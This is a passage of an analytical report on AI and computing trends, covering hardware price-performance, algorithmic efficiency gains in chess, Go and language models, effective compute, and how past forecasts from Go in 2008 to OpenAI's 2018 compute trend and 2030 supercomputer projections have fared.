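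For training compute, GPT-3 and Grok 4 are a better pair to compare. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Price-performance would have risen 5.6-fold in that time at the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit operations. Utilisation growth of 10% a year contributes another factor of 1.6. That leaves a factor of about 180 for spending and running time together. If the later run lasted twice as long, the hardware xAI used was worth about 90 times as much as the hardware OpenAI used. On a logarithmic scale, spending and running time account for about 70% of the increase.

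### What developers paid for chess and Go machines

Thompson and colleagues could find enough actual prices only for chess and Go. They tried to estimate the rest from published indexes of computer prices, including official ones, but none came close to matching the system costs they knew. They then calculated an index for each game from the reported costs of its systems.

Spending on chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Once a machine had beaten the world champion, developers preferred cheaper systems. Spending on Go hardware peaked in 2008 and again in 2016, with AlphaGo. In 2008 MoGo's developers added Monte Carlo tree search and ran the program on supercomputers, hoping to beat a professional on a full-sized board.

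These spending peaks matter for any estimate based on milestones because the best-known systems often had exceptional budgets. A trend line between an ordinary program and one of these systems includes a change in spending, which is a rise if the line ends at AlphaGo and a fall if it starts at Deep Blue. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are a fairer pair to compare because both were at a peak.

Thompson and colleagues put the change in chess costs at about 48% a year, which they consider consistent with Moore's law. For Go, they write that the cost of a gigaflop (a billion FLOP/s) dropped by 117% a year. No price can fall by more than 100%, so the figure must be the rise in computation per dollar. If a dollar buys 2.17 times as much computation each year, the cost of a given amount falls by 1 − 1/2.17, or 54%. The 48% for chess is probably also a rise in computation per dollar, because it lies between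 the annual rises of 41% and 59% implied by doubling every two years and every 18 months. A 48% fall in cost would mean 92% more computation per dollar each year, which is faster than either.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that Go's rate was higher because modern Go programs use graphics chips. However, that rate can't be applied to other machines. If price-performance had grown 117% a year between Deep Blue and AlphaGo, AlphaGo's 2,248 chips would have cost about 1/330 as much as Deep Blue.

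Their growth rates also conflict with their claim that spending rose enormously in all five fields, even after allowing for better hardware. The computing power of chess programs grew 38% a year while price-performance grew 48%, so average spending must have fallen by about 7% a year. In Go, computing power grew 95% a year and price-performance 117%, which implies that spending fell by about 10% a year. Spending could still have risen steeply before each peak. The long decline in chess is also plausible, because the series begins with an IBM mainframe and ends with programs on far cheaper machines. But the cost indexes may cover fewer years than the speed data, so these rates are rough.

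Falling prices matter so much because strength rises only with the logarithm of computing power. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase, 100 more points require 2.6 times as much computing. With price-performance growing 48% a year, a developer on a fixed budget can afford that after about two and a half years. If prices stopped falling, gaining 500 points would require a budget 116 times as large. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress to slow in many fields as chips improve more slowly, though better programs could offset some of the slowdown.

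### Chess programs on old and new machines

The date of a milestone doesn't show how much computing power it took, because better programs need less. Suppose a task takes 10¹² operations with the best program of 1990, and programmers halve that number every two years. By 2010 the task takes about 10⁹ operations. Someone who assumed the program had stayed the same would overestimate the 2010 machine's speed by a factor of about 1,000.

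Chess shows how large this effect can be. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. Such a chip carries out at most about one instruction per clock cycle, or 100 million a second. Feng-hsiung Hsu put Deep Blue at the equivalent of up to 8 trillion a second, about 80,000 times as many. So home computers already had enough processing power to match Kasparov before Deep Blue beat him, but nobody had written a program that could do it.

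Old programs also improve on new machines if they can use the extra speed. Alan Turing's early chess algorithm couldn't, because it looked only two moves ahead. Turing worked it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes for each move. Kasparov and Friedel wrote that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds, which makes it at least 180,000 times as fast. But the algorithm would still choose the same moves.

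*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compares older and newer programs on equal hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, was rated 256 points below the best program of 2013 running on the same number of processors. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, closing that gap would take a machine 11 times as fast, which is equivalent to growth of about 41% a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the 242 points already include some of the benefit of better programs.

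Nearly all of that improvement came in one jump in 2008, when a new version called Deep Rybka 3 appeared. At about the same time, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list, moved some programs to faster computers. Two other rating lists hadn't changed their hardware and also recorded large gains, so the faster computers don't seem to explain the whole jump. The jump was about 120 points larger on the Swedish list than on the other two, which matches the average gain for programs on the Swedish list after the hardware change.

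That gain is small for such a large upgrade. The association had doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and switched from 32-bit to 64-bit software. Grace estimates that the software switch was worth about 30 points and each doubling of cores 30 to 60, leaving between zero and 30 points for the faster processor. (Chess programmers' own rule of thumb is 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors.)

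In 1991, Levy and Newborn attributed nearly all progress in computer chess from 1978 to 1989 to hardware. They found that the best programs gained 200 rating points for each extra ply that faster machines allowed. Grace considers this attribution implausible because it would mean that programmers achieved almost nothing in 11 years. Earlier experiments had also shown that the gain per ply shrinks at the level those programs had reached.

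### Hardware and algorithms in six fields

Grace looked at progress in six areas of computing, using competition results, published records and developers' own tests.

| Field | Progress up to about 2013 | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a logical formula can be true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | None, because the organisers fixed the hardware |
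| Game playing | About 50 Elo points a year in chess and one handicap stone a year in Go | About half, from noisy data |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing power rose ten-thousandfold in 20 years |
| Physics simulation | Large gains in several simulations | About half |
| Operations research | Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year | None, because developers ran old and new versions on modern hardware |
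| Machine learning | Ever smaller gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Grace concluded that, overall, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware improves 40% a year and the gains are compared on a logarithmic scale, the combined rate of improvement is 66% a year at the low end of that range and 96% at the high end.

Grace's figure of about a half is compatible with the 88% that Thompson and colleagues attribute to computing power in chess, because their share includes much of the effect of better programs, which Grace tried to separate out.

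Grace warns that the six fields may not be typical. People notice fields that improve quickly, and the physics and optimisation examples came from sources that had chosen them to show fast progress. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in satisfiability, picked problems to show how much the programs had improved. Solving one of them took 41 seconds in 1994 and 0.02 seconds in 2001, a 2,000-fold gain, though it is unclear how much of this came from faster computers. On another of his problems, no program from 1994 to 2001 finished within 50 minutes.

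The gain also depended on how hard a problem was. Grace compared randomly generated satisfiability problems in competitions two years apart, using the time taken to solve a relatively easy problem of each type. Types that had taken less than a second took 57% longer on average at the later competition, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds took only 12% of their earlier time. A single growth rate for algorithms does not show this difference, and the same difficulty arises with AI training.

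### How much less computation AI training needs

For learning systems, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that a 2019 network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of 72% a year. For language models, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a threefold gain each year.

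More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*).

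The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of LLaMA, Meta's language models. Models of the same generation share their methods and data, so differences between them mostly reflect computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

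The result is very sensitive to *k*. The estimated gain is fourfold with LLaMA 2's *k* of 0.20 and 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's *k* of 0.12. A smaller *k* means computation did less to improve the models, so better methods must have done more. When the uncertainty in *b* is included, the estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

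Errors in estimates of training compute also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. If outsiders have overestimated the computation used to train recent models, as Anthropic says they have for Claude, those models got more from each operation than the data indicate, and algorithmic progress has been faster than estimated.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compares these and other estimates. Its author's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, but there is little public data on how much computation those stages use.

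The essay also shows how comparing two models can badly misstate the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If methods had improved fivefold in that month, the same pace would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The two companies had different methods at the same time. Most studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make one published rate up to nine times slower.

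The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of these problems by holding the hardware and the task constant. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps. Over roughly two years, that is a five- to sixfold gain each year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. But a shorter training time doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because a program can also finish sooner by keeping the chips busier. Methods that suit this task also may not help with others.

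Improving programs also costs money. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked two leading contributors how long their improvements had taken. It estimated about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have cost almost $900,000 in labour, which a calculation of hardware spending leaves out. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

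### Better methods and better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training method and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a training budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

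The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Multiplied together, they give a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most estimates for large models. The experiment covered only pretraining, so it leaves out later advances such as training models to reason.

Patel and Han think the result may understate the importance of methods. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many advances in methods also made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or reducing the memory they need, and an experiment on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

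### Effective compute

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms in a single number called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

If a new method needs a third of the computation the old one needed for the same performance, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Across Ho and colleagues' full range for efficiency growth, it grows between fivefold and 250-fold a year.

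The multiplication works only if a method saves the same proportion of computation in every training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less than one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

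The gain extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP exceeds 20,000-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues convert to 2.23-fold a year. That rate implies a little over 12 years, over which the 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is only 16% a year. The same inventions therefore produce slow or very fast progress depending on the size of the training run.

Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it trains on. The other improvements tested added little, and their benefit didn't grow with scale.

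If efficiency depends on scale, it is not a separate factor from training compute, and multiplying the two can credit inventors with gains that came from larger budgets. Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.42 power of training compute. If that trend continued, a fivefold increase in compute would multiply the measured efficiency gain by 5^0.42, or almost 2, even without any new inventions.

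The weak point of the figure for 10²³ FLOP is extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the figure goes at least five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. They also took the effect of better data from other research instead of measuring it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress may depend on scale, but they had too little data to test this and assumed that it doesn't.

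Effective compute is also an unreliable measure when a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But the saving applies only to abilities the larger model already has, so it doesn't show that the same method, given the larger model's budget, could match a model trained with 30 times as much compute.

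### The fall in OpenAI's training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made public a measure that reflects hardware, budgets and methods together. This measure, pretraining loss, is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A loss of 0.90 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

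OpenAI gave figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that algorithms improved seven times faster. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI systems automating some of the research. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from computing.

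Converting loss into effective compute is also hard, because part of the loss comes from text that is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how large that part is. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 20% of the avoidable loss. A fall in total loss from 0.90 to 0.76 then requires about 85 times as much effective compute if the unavoidable part is 0.5, but 250,000 times as much if it is 0.7.

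The measurements may have problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it came too early to explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that OpenAI's measurement method might explain the shape of the curve, but thezvi doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text.

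Pretraining loss also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason, have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3.

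## How extrapolations over years and decades have fared

Predictions based on past growth in computing have a mixed record. In 1998, Moravec expected cheap computers to match his estimate of the brain's processing power in the 2020s, and they roughly have. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, extended to December 2026, overshoots the largest known training run by a factor of almost two million. The worst misses came from assuming that budgets would keep growing or that programming methods would stay the same.

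### How forecast errors grow

Suppose the price of a component falls 30% in an average year, but by more in some years and less in others. A long-range forecast can go wrong in two ways. Unusual years add up, and the forecaster may have misjudged the average, which does more damage the further ahead the forecast goes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combine the two in a formula for the error in the natural logarithm of the price:

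typical error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is how much the yearly change typically varies, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. For a 20-year forecast based on five past changes, *τ* is 20 and *τ*²/*m* is 80, so most of the squared error comes from misjudging the average. With 37 past changes, *τ*²/*m* drops to 10.8, so the accumulated shocks matter more than misjudging the average.

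The formula treats the price as a random walk, in which each year's surprise has a permanent effect and the forecast starts from the latest price. A log-linear regression assumes instead that a price far from the line will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gives better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and tested the formula on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each date in these records, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from the average of the previous five yearly changes, ignoring later data. The 6,391 forecast errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that years of faster or slower progress tend to cluster together, so they added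 a correction for this. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this well.

For example, the logarithm of transistor prices fell by 0.50 a year over 38 years, with a *K* of 0.24, so a dollar bought 65% more transistors each year. The central forecast for the next 20 years is a gain of *e*^(0.50 × 20), or about 22,000-fold. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.24 × √30.8 = 1.33, or 1.81 with the correction, and a 95% range extends about twice that far on each side. The table also includes memory chips (DRAM), whose price fell almost as fast but much less steadily.

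| Gain per dollar over 20 years | Transistors | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 22,000-fold | 8,100-fold |
| 95% range, basic formula | 1,600 to 300,000 | 130 to 520,000 |
| 95% range, corrected | 630 to 770,000 | 29 to 2.3 million |
| Corrected range as growth per year | 38% to 97% | 18% to 108% |

Both records are long and come from technologies known for steady progress, yet the ranges are very wide. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. Across the 53 records, *K* rises by about 0.76 for each increase of 1.0 in the yearly rate of improvement.

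The test probably makes forecasting look easier than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their results are therefore better evidence about how fast an improving technology will continue to improve than about whether a technology will improve at all.

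### Why a good fit doesn't rule out a break

Growth that is heading for a limit can look exponential for a long time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, makes this point about its own trend. Until growth starts to level off, the data can hardly show when it will.

For example, take a quantity that starts at 1, initially doubles every year, and can never exceed 1,000. If it follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for growth towards a limit, it reaches 31 after five years, compared with 32 for pure doubling. That 3% gap is too small to detect in any milestone series, since a typical chess program lies a factor of six above or below its trend line. After ten years the quantity is at 506 instead of 1,024, and after 15 years it is at 970 instead of 32,768.

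Growth can also exceed an extrapolated trend. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months. Extending that trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted 110-fold growth. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to ordinary systems after 2010 shows about 40-million-fold growth over the same period.

Farmer and Lafond's records contain several breaks like these, and the forecast errors they measured include the breaks' effects. Those errors show how much breaks matter for an average technology, but they don't show whether a particular technology's trend is about to change.

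### The 2008 forecast for Go

In August 2008 the Go program MoGo, running on 800 cores of a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a handicap of nine stones. Robert Hearn of Dartmouth College then estimated how long it would take a program to beat Kim without a handicap:

1. One of MoGo's programmers said that doubling the computation let the program win 63% of games against its earlier self.
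2. A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so a full stone requires four times the computation.
3. At a doubling every two years, computers become four times as fast in four years.
4. Kim thought a game with eight stones would be hard, so the program had about eight stones to gain, which would take 32 years.

That put victory around 2040. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than eight years after the calculation.

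The forecast's error did not come from its estimate of how much hardware speed improves play. A 63% win rate is a lead of 92 Elo points, and Thompson and colleagues later found an average gain of 74 points per doubling in Go. Using their figure would have produced a less accurate forecast of 40 years.

The hardware improved faster than Hearn assumed because DeepMind used many specialised chips. Doubling every two years would have given a 14-fold gain by 2016, worth just under two stones. AlphaGo's 48 TPUs could perform up to 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each of MoGo's cores could perform 10 to 20 billion, a plausible range for 2008, the gain was 275-fold to 550-fold. By Hearn's rule, that is worth four to four and a half stones, about half of what the program needed.

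Better programming must have accounted for the rest. This is even clearer for AlphaZero, which outperformed that version of AlphaGo in 2017 on just four TPUs. If they were first-generation chips, its hardware advantage over MoGo accounted for less than three stones. Hearn's calculation also counted only the computation used during a game, while DeepMind's programs had done much of their computation beforehand, in training.

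Hearn himself warned that the estimate was pessimistic in assuming no improvement in Monte Carlo tree search, and optimistic in assuming that the 63% gain would continue indefinitely. Ten years seemed intuitively more reasonable to him, but he thought better algorithms would shorten the 32 years by only about a decade. Someone on the same mailing list predicted in reply that a win would come in closer to ten years, because of new methods, larger borrowed supercomputers and the rapid improvement of graphics chips. That forecast was much better, though it relied on advances that nobody could yet describe.

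### Predictions of game strength for 2000 and 2010

In 1990 Victor Allis and two colleagues predicted how well computers would play various games in 2000. They judged each game separately instead of extending a growth rate. Hsu reproduces their list, and the table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| Level predicted for 2000 | Game | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Nine Men's Morris | Solved by 1995 |
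| Solved | Go-Moku | Solved by 1995 |
| Solved | Awari, a game of sowing seeds | Solved in 2002 |
| Better than any person | Othello | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 |
| Better than any person | Renju, a restricted form of Go-Moku | Solved in 2000 |
| Equal to the world champion | Chess | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Amateur | Go on the full board | Handtalk played at about the level of an average club player in 1997 |

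This is a good record for ten-year forecasts. (The list of solved games also included Connect Four and Qubic, but people had already solved both by 1990.)

The researchers whose survey Hsu summarises made a second list of predictions in 2000, for 2010. They expected awari, checkers and Othello to be solved by then. Awari was solved in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but Othello was not solved until 2023. They again correctly predicted that Go programs would play at amateur level. Hsu puts the best programs of 2010 at amateur 1-dan.

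Go therefore stayed in the lowest category for two decades, and both predictions about it were correct. AlphaGo beat Lee six years after the second prediction came due. Broad categories made the forecasts easier to get right but hid most of the progress within them. Go programs advanced from the level of average club players to that of strong amateurs, and they needed fewer and fewer handicap stones against professionals.

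### Dates for faster hardware

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2017. He chose that speed because it was a common estimate of the brain's computing capacity, though he noted that computing speed doesn't easily translate into intelligence. The fastest machine in 2016 ran at 9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and speeds had been growing 82% a year.

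At 82% a year, the remaining 10.8-fold gain would take four years, so he should have written 2020. His date may be left over from the 2015 draft that this version replaced. *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*, a reference list, gives 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for Tianhe-2, the fastest computer of that time. If someone had misread this as 3.4 × 10¹⁷, growth of 82% a year would have led to 2017.

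In May 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, at 1.102 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). Nordhaus's stated date was five years too early, and the corrected date was about two years too early. Japan's Fugaku had reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020, the year given by the corrected forecast, but only with 32-bit numbers, while the ranking uses 64-bit.

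Growth at the top of the ranking has since slowed further:

| Period | Fastest ranked computer at the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | 0.093 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 82% |
| June 2016–May 2022 | 1.102 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 52% |
| May 2022–November 2026 | 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 17% |

The last figure is for China's LineShine, from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 ranking, the fewest since it began in 1993. Companies are buying the chips and memory for AI data centres, most of which never appear in the ranking, so the low count doesn't mean that computing as a whole has slowed. A forecaster who followed the same list for 20 years would see growth fall sharply while total computing capacity was growing unusually fast.

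Moravec estimated the brain's power at about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and predicted that cheap computers would match it in the 2020s. At the 2023 price of the RX 7600 graphics chip, $1,000 bought 7.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, Moravec's forecast, made 25 years earlier, was about right.

Kurzweil used a brain estimate a hundred times as high, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, part of The Singularity Is Near. According to a list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2020. In 2023, the RX 7600 still fell short of that performance per dollar by a factor of about 130. The shortfall is 24-fold if we count 8-bit operations on the more expensive RTX 4090. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI found for recent AI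 chips, the 130-fold gap would take about 12 years to close, which would make Kurzweil's date roughly 15 years too early.

The two forecasts differ in their estimates of the brain and their assumptions about computers. Kurzweil expected growth to keep accelerating, but it hasn't. His prediction that computers could simulate a whole brain by 2025 is harder to judge, because estimates of the speed required range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending mostly on how much detail the simulation includes.

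### The training trend of 2018

By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, training compute would have doubled 32 times in the 110 months to December 2026, reaching about 9 × 10³² FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have passed that level in early 2021, more than four years before Grok 4 appeared.

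Secret training runs can't explain a difference this large. The forecast had already failed long before companies became so secretive. When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, the predicted amount of computation was nearly 300 times what GPT-3 used.

Part of the extrapolation's failure comes from OpenAI's high compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Using Epoch AI's lower estimate changes both the starting point and the growth rate.

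| AlphaGo Zero's training compute | Growth rate used | Extrapolation to December 2026 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP (OpenAI) | Doubling every 3.4 months | 9 × 10³² FLOP | 1.8 million times as much |
| 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Epoch AI) | 4.15-fold a year, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.6 times as much |

The close match in the second row is partly luck, since that row uses only two systems, but changing one figure removed nearly all of the error.

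Several people argued at the time that the trend couldn't last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years even as chips became cheaper. A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Google or Amazon, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, spending 1% of GDP or $200 billion, could keep up for five or six. If new kinds of chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend might last another three or four years, so he gave ten years as the outer limit.

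Carey's formula contains a small mistake. Computation grew tenfold every 0.97 years, but he treated 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correction, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which shortens his limits by a few months and strengthens his conclusion.

Others expected the trend to continue. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected it to last another five years using proven hardware. By mid-2023 that would have meant a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 300 times the computation used for Grok 4. In a survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), experts put the probability that the trend would last ten years at more than 75%. Assuming Carey's starting cost and a tenfold fall in chip prices every four years, the largest experiment at the end of that decade would cost about $660 trillion,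 around six times annual world output. The respondents may not have worked out the cost. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar failure of expert judgement in US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Carey correctly predicted that the trend would end, but it didn't end because of cost. GPT-3 used only twice as much computation as OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so it cost far less than $20 billion. Carey had presented his dates as upper limits and allowed for an earlier end if AI research proved less useful than expected.

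In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar conclusion. They argued that the trend had at most a few years left and that a slowdown might already have begun. Besides cost, they cited the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors in one training run. Growth had already slowed by the measure OpenAI used in 2018.

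Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was more concerned with what the trend meant for AI's abilities. He argued that if recent advances had required 300,000 times as much computation, then researchers were getting less from each increase than people had thought, and progress might slow once spending stopped growing so fast. Someone who sees only how steeply computation has grown may assume that AI is improving just as fast.

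One of Carey's milestones was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a middle estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He expected the trend to reach it within 3.5 years, but Grok 4 came close only after seven. The milestone is informative about a program's ability only if the program learns as efficiently as a brain, and a count of operations isn't enough to tell whether it does. Garfinkel's own prediction has fared less well so far. Training compute has grown more slowly than the 2018 trend, yet Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have accelerated on three of four measures, partly because methods improved.

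### Projections to 2030

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues made the most detailed public projection of AI hardware in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They collected data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, fitted trends to those that ranked in the top ten when they started operating, and extended the trends from xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Largest machine, June 2030 |
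|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6-fold | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9-fold | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0-fold | 9 gigawatts |

Small choices noticeably change the projections. Doubling Colossus's power every 12 months gives 11 gigawatts by June 2030, while doubling it every 13 months, the less rounded figure in the same paper, gives about 9. The starting point matters more. Colossus was eight times as fast as the leading machine of nine months earlier, so it may have been well above the trend. Extending the same growth from that earlier machine gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2030, less than a third of the published figure. The data also cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

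So far the projection has held up. The trend from Colossus, extended to November 2026, implies a machine with the power of about 920,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest sites, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s. The larger one therefore has at least 1.06 million, slightly more than the projection. The comparison is inexact because a site may contain more than one supercomputer and the two studies may convert chips into H100s differently.

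Pilz and colleagues think the supply of chips and money could probably keep up until 2030. Two million chips would be 1 to 27% of that year's production, depending on how fast factories expand. The $200 billion for hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building, looked possible in 2025, when Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a year and Amazon more than $100 billion. Plans have grown since then. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, intends to invest more than $74 billion in two US supercomputing campuses.

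Power is the harder limit. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site uses that much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would need less, between 1 and 5 gigawatts. Companies can also split a run between several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done, to get around the limits of a single site. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One company could therefore have more than nine gigawatts three years before the projected date, though the power would be spread across several sites and only some of it would go to training.

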